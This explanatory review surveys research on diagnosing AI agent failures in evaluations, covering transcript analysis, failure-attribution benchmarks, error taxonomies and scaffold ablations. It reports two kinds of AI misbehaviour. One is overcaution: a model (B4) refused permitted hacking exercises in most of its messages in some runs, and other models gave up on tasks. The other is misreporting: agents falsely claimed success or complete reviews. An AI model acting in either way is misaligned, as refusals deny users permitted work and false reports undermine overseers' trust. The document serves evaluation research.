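The UK AI Security Institute used transcripts of hacking exercises to study models' willingness to work. Nine models, released by two developers between February 2024 and May 2025, each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. The tasks ranged from novice to expert level. The agent had a Linux machine and five tools, for running Python, running shell commands, disassembling programs, decompiling them and submitting a flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Wrong flags carried no penalty. If the model wrote a message without calling a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

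The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. To find out why runs failed, the researchers read a sample of failed runs on ten tasks, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and then searched for specific phrases and behaviours.

The transcript lengths revealed the refusals mentioned earlier. They came from a model the study calls B4, which produced transcripts of roughly 800 messages in about 30% of its runs. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, so the scaffold treated it as a wrong answer and the run continued. Across 710 attempts, B4 called that tool 60,000 times.

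Refusals explain a failure best when the agent did almost nothing else, as with B4. A refusal somewhere in a transcript is much weaker evidence. B5, the same developer's newest model, used a stock refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. It was still one of the two newest models that solved 55% of the tasks.

Even for B4, it is unclear how much the refusals lowered the score. If they were spread at random over its attempts, removing them would multiply its success rate per attempt by about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). They may instead have been concentrated on tasks it would have failed anyway. The researchers looked closely at ten failed attempts by each model, on tasks that no model had solved. On seven of those tasks B4 hardly used Python or the shell, but the other eight models failed them too. AISI believes B4 might have scored much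 higher without the refusals, but says it cannot tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it never attempted.

Three other models, A1, B2 and B3, began the work and then politely gave up. A1 opened one message with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration" and called the obstacle insurmountable. B2 suggested ending the session, thanked the user for participating and said goodbye. The median message from these models was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the others. Long messages became more common as a run went on.

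To measure this, AISI had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". Checking whole transcripts at once was less reliable. On ten unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 made statements like this, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20% to 60% of their messages.

The scaffold may have made matters worse. Every message without a tool call triggered another request to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the context window. AISI suggests that changing the prompts might have made these models call tools more often. The transcripts also showed that A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high". This may also have caused failures, and the researchers would not have noticed it from the scores alone.

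AISI did not rerun the tasks with a different set-up. It acknowledges that its data do not show which of these problems would be fixed by different prompts, a different scaffold or jailbreaking (prompting designed to overcome refusals).

### What agents report about their own failures

A1's explanation, given in its farewell message, was that it did not have access to the program files it needed. If so, the environment may have been broken; otherwise, A1 had overlooked the files or failed to open them. A reader can't tell which from the message alone, but someone who inspects the machine can.

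Agents often claim success in runs that failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by eight models on τ²-bench. In 36% of them, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through. In 44%, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer over to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. The rate of success claims was 45% on the airline tasks and 47% on the shop tasks, but only 3% on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents recorded "success" in 76% of 1,879 failed runs that ended with an explicit status. Some of the airline claims may have been true, since audits have found airline tasks that reject correct work, but this is much less likely to explain the claims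 on the shop tasks or in AppWorld.

Stronger models do not necessarily declare failure more readily. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer-use tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although it failed 71 tasks.

Models are also overconfident when they assess finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, then gave each solution to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the solution was to be correct. The average estimates were 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the actual success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. OpenAI considers roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken. Even if all of those tasks had rejected correct solutions,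 the true success rates would be about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the models' estimates, though only narrowly for Opus 4.5.

When the researchers asked the reviewers to look for bugs instead, the reviewers confidently approved 45% of failed solutions, down from 72%. The new instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in good and bad solutions alike, so it did not help the model tell them apart. But looking for bugs sometimes produces a useful explanation. In one task, a reviewer with the ordinary instruction gave a small fix an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because a later part of the program would leave the newly added field out of its output. The fix did fail, and a programmer could test the explanation by correcting that part and running the tests again.

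Whether an agent reports its work accurately also depends on the circumstances. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The rate at which agents falsely reported the task as complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Because the researchers made both changes together, it is unclear which one caused the increase. Still, the result suggests that agents can't be relied on to report a missing tool.

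A transcript can often expose a false report, because it records what the agent did as well as what it claimed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers reviewing tasks in which agents had to read a set of files. The agents left at least one of these files unopened in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the final reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files.

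These studies measure whether agents know or admit that they failed, which is easier to check than whether they give the right reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model's explanation of its own decision is unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that asking for one may change the decision. However, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that reading such explanations helped people predict how a model would answer related questions, though it studied single answers, not long runs with tools. An agent's account of its failure can therefore suggest explanations to test, but it is poor evidence for any of them.

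### Using models to judge models

If models are unreliable about their own work, using them to label transcripts may seem only to repeat the problem. The judge can make mistakes too, so someone has to evaluate the judge, then check that evaluation, and so on. Having a strong model read very long transcripts several times is also expensive, and the money could pay for more runs.

Kirgis and colleagues reply to this objection that reading is easier than acting. A model that cannot work coherently through thousands of steps may still be able to recognise one behaviour in a fixed text. They claim only that such labels provide useful information at a reasonable cost, not that they are perfect. AISI's spending supports the point about cost. It paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one statement, so checking all 6,390 at that rate would cost about £2,100.

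Whether reading is easier depends on what the judge has to find. Refusals are visible in the text, and the judge in the Cybench example recognised them almost perfectly. Success can be much harder to recognise. Advani asked five models, using several prompts, to distinguish false claims of success on τ²-bench from true ones. None scored above 0.65 AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple statistical classifier trained on correctly labelled runs reached 0.83, using little more than the words in the transcript. Most of the five judges were fairly old models, so newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason not to ask a judge a broad question and trust its answer.

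The regress stops when people check a sample of the labels, though people also disagree, as the two audits of τ-Bench's airline tasks show. Evaluators should check failed and successful runs separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a behaviour occurs in 20% of both, and that the judge catches every case. If it also raises a false alarm in 25% of the other failed runs but only 5% of the other successful ones, it will flag 40% of failures and 24% of successes. The behaviour will then seem linked to failure when it is not. This could easily happen if failed runs are longer and give the judge more to misread, or if the judge is told which runs failed and becomes more likely to flag problems in them.

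## How accurate diagnoses from transcripts are

A refusal is easy to find in a transcript, but it is harder to decide which of fifty steps made a run fail. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the step, or the agent in a team, that caused the failure. Most of the research concerns teams, in which one agent plans the work and others browse the web, read files or write code. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models name the same step as human experts. Models have improved a lot, but on long runs they still disagree with the experts more often than not, and the experts often disagree with each other.

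### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the target that most later work uses. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step t. Someone replaces that action with a correct one, keeps the steps before it, and lets the later steps change accordingly. The mistake is a decisive error if

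Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause. Researchers then compare a method's answers with the experts' labels:

agent-level accuracy = runs in which the method names the labelled agent ÷ all runs

step-level accuracy = runs in which the method names the labelled step ÷ all runs

Which step gets blamed depends on what is assumed to happen after an action is corrected. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions become correct too. Taken literally, this can put the blame on a harmless mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3, fixes it at step 5 and then ruins the task at step 20. If every action from step 3 onwards were correct, the run would succeed, so step 3 would count as the earliest decisive error, even though most human readers would blame step 20.

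*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the decisive step is the checker's, because the team could still have recovered until then. The older definition would instead pick the step where the first agent invented the fact. Two careful readers who agree about what happened in a run can therefore name different decisive steps.

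### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. The tasks were questions from AssistantBench and GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team for each question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

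Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named the agent and the step most responsible for the failure, explained their choice and noted any doubts. They had doubts about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they discussed until everyone agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took 84 hours and involved checks such as visiting websites to see whether a browsing agent had overlooked information there.

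The researchers then prompted GPT-4o to find the errors in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole transcript and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The table gives the results when GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the team's question.

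| Prompt | Agent, CaptainAgent runs | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, CaptainAgent runs | Step, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

The study's best-known figures are 53.5% accuracy at naming the right agent and 14.2% at naming the right step. Both are averages over the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer provided, but they come from different prompts. GPT-4o reached 53.5% when it read the whole transcript at once. With that prompt, it named the right step only 8.7% of the time, less than the 11.6% expected from guessing. It reached 14.2% when it read the transcript one step at a time.

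Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o had trouble finding specific information in a long text. Accuracy did fall with length, and step-level accuracy was close to zero with all three prompts on Magentic-One runs of more than 90 steps. Accepting any answer within five steps of the label raised the all-at-once result on Magentic-One runs to 43%. But that window covers up to 11 steps, a large part of many runs.

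Some of the difficulty came from how the task was presented rather than from diagnosis itself. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the transcripts and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. With the all-at-once prompt, GPT-4o's step-level accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6% to 24%. Before these changes, the model may have been miscounting steps or looking for a different kind of error than the annotators were.

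An evaluator may care less about single runs than about which part of a system fails most often. Diagnoses from all three prompts correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the member of Magentic-One that made decisive errors most often. Mistakes about individual runs can cancel out in such a total, but only if they aren't biased in one direction.

### Newer models and methods

Models released since then do much better on the same benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with no special method. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the CaptainAgent runs and 25% to 39% of the Magentic-One runs. They still name the right agent more often than the right step. For example, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the Magentic-One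 runs and the right step in 36%.

A common problem when diagnosing failures from transcripts is that the effects of an error can look worse than the error itself. In one Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the next steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page. A reader who looks for the worst step will probably choose one of those attempts. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination.

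Their method, SOAP, does not ask a model for its opinion. It feeds the transcript to a small open model and examines the model's internal representation of each step. Steps that fit poorly with the patterns common in other failed runs get a high error score. SOAP then passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

final score of a step = its own error score + γ × average error score of the later steps that depend on it

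Here γ is between 0 and 1. SOAP estimates how much a later step depends on an earlier one from the model's attention to the earlier step when it processes the later one. It computes its basic scores without labelled steps, but the researchers used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, start from a user's complaint. A language model finds the complaint in the transcript and rates earlier steps by how far they introduced the error or merely passed it on. SIRCA joins these steps into a graph of how the error spread, and the model proposes repairs. Each combination of repairs gets a score:

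repair score = 0.50 × share of error paths blocked + 0.35 × sufficiency + 0.15 × minimality − a small penalty for each extra repair

SIRCA never carries out the repairs. The model judges whether a repair would be sufficient, and the paths come from a graph that SIRCA built largely from the model's own ratings. A high score therefore shows that the explanation is coherent but doesn't show that the repair works.

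Who&When contains no user complaints, so SIRCA writes a substitute complaint from what is known about the failure. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SIRCA named the right step in 44.4% of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with about 33% for the best rival method. The improvement on the Magentic-One runs was much smaller. Jiang and colleagues also tested SIRCA on 50 runs from telecommunications work, with real complaints and sometimes several labelled causes. It found 36% of the labelled causes on average, more than simple prompting did, but only about 20% of the steps it named were labelled causes, compared with 23% for simple prompting.

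| Method and model | Right step, CaptainAgent runs | Right step, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o (2025) | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Prompting alone, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Prompting alone, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| SIRCA, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.6% | 25.9% |
| SIRCA, Kimi K3 | 39.7% | 31.0% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The best accuracy is about half on short runs and just under 40% on long ones, and a plain prompt to a strong model does about as well as the special methods. Small differences in the table mean little, because the studies used different subsets of the runs and some gave the model more information than others. Some subsets may also have been small, since 11 correct answers out of 28 would give the 39.3%. SOAP's result is impressive for such a small model. In the same comparison, GPT-4o scored only 14.8% and 6.9% when it read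 everything at once.

Zheng and colleagues think that small models' activations hold more information about the answer than their responses show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, and it found the right step in 47.6% of the CaptainAgent runs. With the best prompt, the same model found it in 14.3%. But the classifier was trained on Who&When's labels, so it may partly have learned the annotators' habits. According to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), the labelled errors in Who&When tend to come early, and a classifier could use that pattern to pick the right step without detecting what went wrong.

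### More complete transcripts and artificial errors

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received, such as its instructions. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to diagnose reliably. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs by CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a programming agent. It includes the agents' complete inputs and the means to run each system again.

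With the inputs and a description of the system, a judge that could search the transcript named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without them, it got 54% and 17%. So an evaluator who saves only the agents' messages loses much of the evidence about where a run went wrong.

Another way to get better labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. This is much stronger evidence that the labelled step caused the failure than an expert's reading of the transcript. It is not conclusive for every run, because the agent might have failed on a second attempt even without the error.

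Artificial errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues in Who&When Pro that help reveal the labels. It also found that on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes artificial and natural errors, a classifier that read each turn in isolation tied with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the artificial errors but worse on the natural ones, so a different mixture would have changed the ranking. Accuracy on artificial errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will explain an ordinary failed evaluation.

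### Doubts about the labels

A model's diagnosis can differ from the label and still be correct. Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 GAIA cases among Who&When's Magentic-One runs and considered the labels uncertain in 14 of them. GPT-4o's diagnosis matched the labelled step in 24% of the uncertain cases and 44% of the clear ones. GPT-5's matched in 7% and 53%.

They found three sources of uncertainty, and some cases had more than one:

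- In nine cases, the team made several separate attempts within one run. In one run, it first looked for a web page by scrolling and later tried a calendar, and each attempt failed for its own reasons.
- In five cases, two agents shared the blame. The planning agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one and did not report the problem.
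- In seven cases, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

These results probably exaggerate how much the labels matter. Runs with several attempts tend to be long, and models do worse on long runs even when the label is right. Ma and colleagues also began to doubt the labels after comparing them with the models' answers. If those answers influenced which cases they called uncertain, the models scored lower on those cases partly because of how the cases were sorted. The numbers are also small, as GPT-5's 7% is one case in 14. Both models missed about half of the clear cases, so bad labels cannot explain all of their errors.

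*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark that keeps the disagreements between experts. Three experts independently read each of 289 transcripts and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts their starting with code.

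MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and asks a model for a ranking of its own. The score rewards a model for putting the widely marked steps near the top:

DCG = sum over ranks r of gain(r) ÷ log₂(r + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the model's ranking ÷ DCG of the best possible ranking

The gain is larger for steps that more experts marked. When the top five steps are counted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the automatically assembled teams and 0.44 on Magentic-One, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings.

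In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad by accepting only one answer. This is partly true, but they also tested newer models than GPT-4o and changed both the labels and the scoring rule. Step-level accuracy on Who&When itself has risen to about 50% on short runs with the old labels, so the models have also improved. Treating every mark as a valid perspective is also generous, because some of the steps that only one expert marked may be that expert's mistakes.

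Choosing the majority view does not remove this problem. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents a benchmark of 486 failed runs from τ²-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, each labelled by three annotators. At least two annotators agreed on a label in 98.2% of the τ²-bench runs and 91.9% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs. But OpenAI's audit found many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and failed runs are especially likely to come from those tasks, so the agent may have made no decisive error in some of them. Annotators who are asked to find the agent's mistake should be able to answer that there was none. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) did something similar with 100 failed runs on another benchmark, excluding 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

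### Naming the type of error

Evaluators often want to know what kind of mistake an agent makes, so that they can fix it everywhere. For this they use a taxonomy, a fixed list of error types. To check whether people apply the list consistently, researchers usually calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two readers who agree on 80% of runs when chance would give 50% have a κ of 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1.

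The best-known catalogue of agent failures is MAST, which lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. These fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that MAST's creators developed it from 150 transcripts, with agreement between experts at a κ of 0.88, and then published more than 1,600 labelled transcripts from seven systems.

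Many of the labels describe what a failure looks like but not what caused it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agent, and the most common of the 14 failure types was repeating earlier steps, at 15.7%. An agent may repeat a step because it has lost track of the result, because a tool keeps failing, or because it can't find a better approach, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

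*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers single agents as well as teams, and its list of error types includes technical faults such as missing files and rate limits. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts, an average of 5.7 per transcript. About 42% of the errors were bad formatting or ignored instructions. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved 18% joint accuracy (locating an error and naming its type) on GAIA transcripts and 5% on programming ones. Even a perfect score would not explain why an agent failed, because a list of errors does not show which of them caused the failure.

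Deshpande and colleagues describe the agreement between their annotators as high, citing the fact that reviewers changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of the recorded operations. They did not calculate a κ. The low rate of changes is weak evidence of agreement because the reviewers were checking existing labels and most operations contained no error. A reviewer who simply approved every label would have had a change rate of 0%.

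In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present another taxonomy. To see how agents break down, they lengthened tasks in controlled increments, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions do not make the task count as longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, includes more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks.

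A model judge then sorted the failures into seven overlapping types:

- disturbances in the environment
- misread instructions
- false assumptions
- planning errors
- accumulated earlier mistakes
- memory limits
- forgotten constraints

On a trial set of 40 transcripts, agreement was κ = 0.61 between human annotators and κ = 0.84 between the judge and the human labels. The judge's agreement may be this high partly because the researchers' calibration fitted it to their conventions for borderline cases.

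Planning and memory errors made up a larger share of failures as tasks grew longer, and Wang and colleagues infer that larger models alone will not fix them. The experiment gives good evidence that length lowers success, because the researchers varied the length directly. But they did not vary planning or memory, and longer runs offer more opportunities to plan badly, so a judge could find more planning errors even if something else caused the agents to fail. The experiment also did not test whether a stronger model would make fewer such errors.

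Agreement varies widely between studies. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues report agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached only 0.40 on whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other. Judges agree more with experts when given more evidence. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed with experts at 0.53 when it read only the transcript, while an agent with all the evidence and a structured rubric reached 0.75.

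### Agreement is not causation

All of these figures measure whether readers give the same answer. In an invented example, three experts read 40 failed runs and agree that each one failed because the agent skipped a check. An evaluator then restarts each run at the point where the agent skipped the check and makes the agent do it, and 15% of the runs succeed. When the evaluator restarts the runs from the same point with nothing changed, 15% also succeed. The experts correctly saw that the agent skipped the check, but skipping it did not cause the failures.

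Readers can easily make the same mistake. They all see the same transcript, so if it omits the agent's instructions, none of them see those instructions. They also know that the run failed, and they will all be drawn to a conspicuous mistake near the end. Discussing a case until everyone agrees raises agreement without adding evidence about what would have happened without the suspected cause. A model judge that imitates these readers will repeat their errors and still score well when compared with their diagnoses.

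Ma and colleagues edited failed runs, ran them again, and found that several different edits could each repair the same run. Two readers who blamed different steps could therefore both be right, so disagreement does not show that a diagnosis is wrong.

This also limits what benchmarks with human labels can measure. When Chen and colleagues added a step to one method that re-ran parts of the failed runs to check its diagnoses, its step-level accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. But they measured accuracy against the experts' labels, so if a re-run had shown that the experts were wrong, reporting this would have lowered the method's score.

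Many methods define the step they are looking for by what would happen if someone corrected it, then ask a model to imagine the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite AgentLocate, whose paper acknowledges that its judge "does not execute" the correction but reasons about it from the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tried to count how many of 41 papers on agent failure had changed a run partway through. They had two language models read the papers. One counted 22, and the other, which applied a stricter definition, counted 13.

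## Adding tools, changing scaffolds and raising budgets

Many suspected causes of failure, such as a missing program, a weak scaffold or a budget that runs out, lie outside the model. Evaluators control these parts of the set-up, so they can test each one by running the same model on the same tasks with and without one change and comparing the success rates. If the change removes or replaces a component, researchers call the experiment an ablation.

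### Comparing two set-ups

An ablation measures the effect of one component only if everything else stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test of an agent's memory doesn't isolate the memory's effect if the prompt, token budget or scoring also changes. This is easy to get wrong because one change often causes others. A new tool's description uses tokens before the agent starts, and an elaborate scaffold usually makes more calls to the model.

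*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compares plain web-browsing agents with agents that have add-on modules for storing skills or memories from earlier tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, a plain agent with a larger allowance of steps had the best average success rate with all three models in the study. If evaluators compare an agent that has a memory module with a plain agent that gets fewer steps, they may credit the module with a gain that came from the extra steps.

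Evaluators also need repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers used, so a published improvement of two or three points may be noise. Scores vary more on small sets of tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models attempted 15 of τ-Bench's retail tasks once with each of four scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points, or four tasks. But when the researchers repeated one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's set-ups with nothing changed, its score rose by 13.3 points.

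If success rises by more than chance would explain, the component was one cause of the failures in that set-up. The gain does not show how the component helped, but evaluators can test that too. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), researchers removed parts of a scaffold that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used on 241 simulated science tasks. They had defined beforehand the error that each part was supposed to prevent. For the agent's memory of earlier observations, the error was repeating at least three observations whose results the agent already knew. Hiding the memory raised the number of tasks with this error from 14 to 48. Each version ran only once, but the increase is large and supports the claim that the memory works by preventing repetition.

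If the agent's performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The component may be irrelevant, but the agent may also never have used the new tool, the change may have been too small, a second fault may still block the task, or there may have been too few runs to detect an effect. The transcripts will at least show whether the agent used the tool.

A fall in success means the change did some harm, perhaps by filling the context window or clashing with habits the model learned in training. The old component may still have been faulty, because a replacement can remove one fault and introduce a worse one.

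### Missing tools

Using Docent, Transluce found that GPT-4o kept calling software packages during InterCode tasks that were not installed on the test machine. Adding the packages was a simple test of whether their absence caused failures, and it raised the success rate from 68.6% to 78%. The missing packages therefore explain about 30% of the failures (9.4 of 31.4 points). Transluce's announcement gives no uncertainty interval for the gain, but the change was narrow and targeted a specific problem in the transcripts.

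A few months earlier, researchers had already shown that low scores on InterCode owed a lot to the set-up. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in the benchmark's original paper. Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and a more advanced scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72 of 100. Then Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported 81 of 85, or 95%. The team, from Palisade Research, used fairly ordinary methods:

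- They installed the programs and packages that the agent had tried to use.
- They showed the agent its whole history instead of the last five steps, and up to 3,500 characters of each output instead of 500.
- They made the model write its commands in a fixed format.
- They prompted it to reason before each action and to make a plan partway through.
- They allowed 30 turns instead of 10, and five attempts at each task.

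The jump from 29% or 72% to 95% exaggerates the effect of these changes. The 29% came from a different model, Gemini 1.0, and the Palisade team excluded 15 tasks. Twelve of these needed internet resources that were unavailable, two needed the agent to see images, and the last, task 59, had an outdated answer. If EnIGMA failed all 15, its score on the remaining tasks would be 85%. The best Palisade agent also used a stronger model, o1-preview, to plan.

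A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o throughout. It solved 43 of the 85 tasks in up to ten attempts with a set-up like the original one, and 79 in up to five attempts with the new set-up when it also made the plans. The old set-up was therefore responsible for most of GPT-4o's failures on these tasks. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, but the agent with the old set-up could have drawn on the same memory.

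Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of their best agent at a time.

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o makes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No added packages | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of five minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed output format | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini does the reasoning and chooses the actions | 71 |

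With the packages removed, the agent solved three fewer tasks, a drop of 3.5 points. This is much smaller than the 9.4 points Transluce gained by adding packages. An agent with 30 turns and five attempts has more chances to find a way around a missing program. The drop may even be due to chance, since three tasks that change result at random will all change in the same direction a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, only the last two changes in the table had effects clearly larger than chance would produce.

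Agents can be good at working around a missing tool. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests by government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. Two anonymous open models, E and F, attempted the hacking exercises in Cybench and InterCode ten times each. The testers then took away either the tools for running shell commands or the tool for running Python. Both languages remained installed, so the agents ran shell commands from Python, or Python from the shell. Success rates fell slightly, but the effect was not significant in a statistical model of all the results.

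The workarounds used many more tokens, however. On InterCode, removing the Python tool multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F. Part of this increase may be due to the instructions, which still mentioned the missing tool, and the agents sometimes tried to call it. An "unavailable tool" error in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the missing tool caused the failure. With a tight token budget, though, the workaround could itself make the agent fail by using too many tokens.

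### METR's comparison of scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI put a lot of work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex. If an evaluator uses a simpler scaffold, critics can reasonably suspect that the scaffold caused the agent's failures. In February 2026, METR tested whether this was true of its own measurements.

METR normally uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start additional agents to search code or make plans. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list, and each developer optimised its product for its own models.

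METR had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, at first with the same token budgets (8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5). It estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the actual results and recalculating the time horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly the 50% expected if there were no difference. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not a statistically significant difference.

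METR also looked for problems that might have lowered the products' scores. It read the transcripts of tasks on which the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds, found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. Opus 4.5's results with Claude Code were still improving as the agent used more tokens, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. The time horizon barely changed. Both changes favoured the products, which makes the finding that they had no advantage more convincing.

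The test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for one scaffold, because METR's time horizons are very imprecise, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The share of samples that one scaffold wins indicates which is probably better, but not by how much. METR also thinks small changes to the products, such as a prompt not to give up early, could help moderately. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better, but it doubts that using this version would more than double the time horizon.

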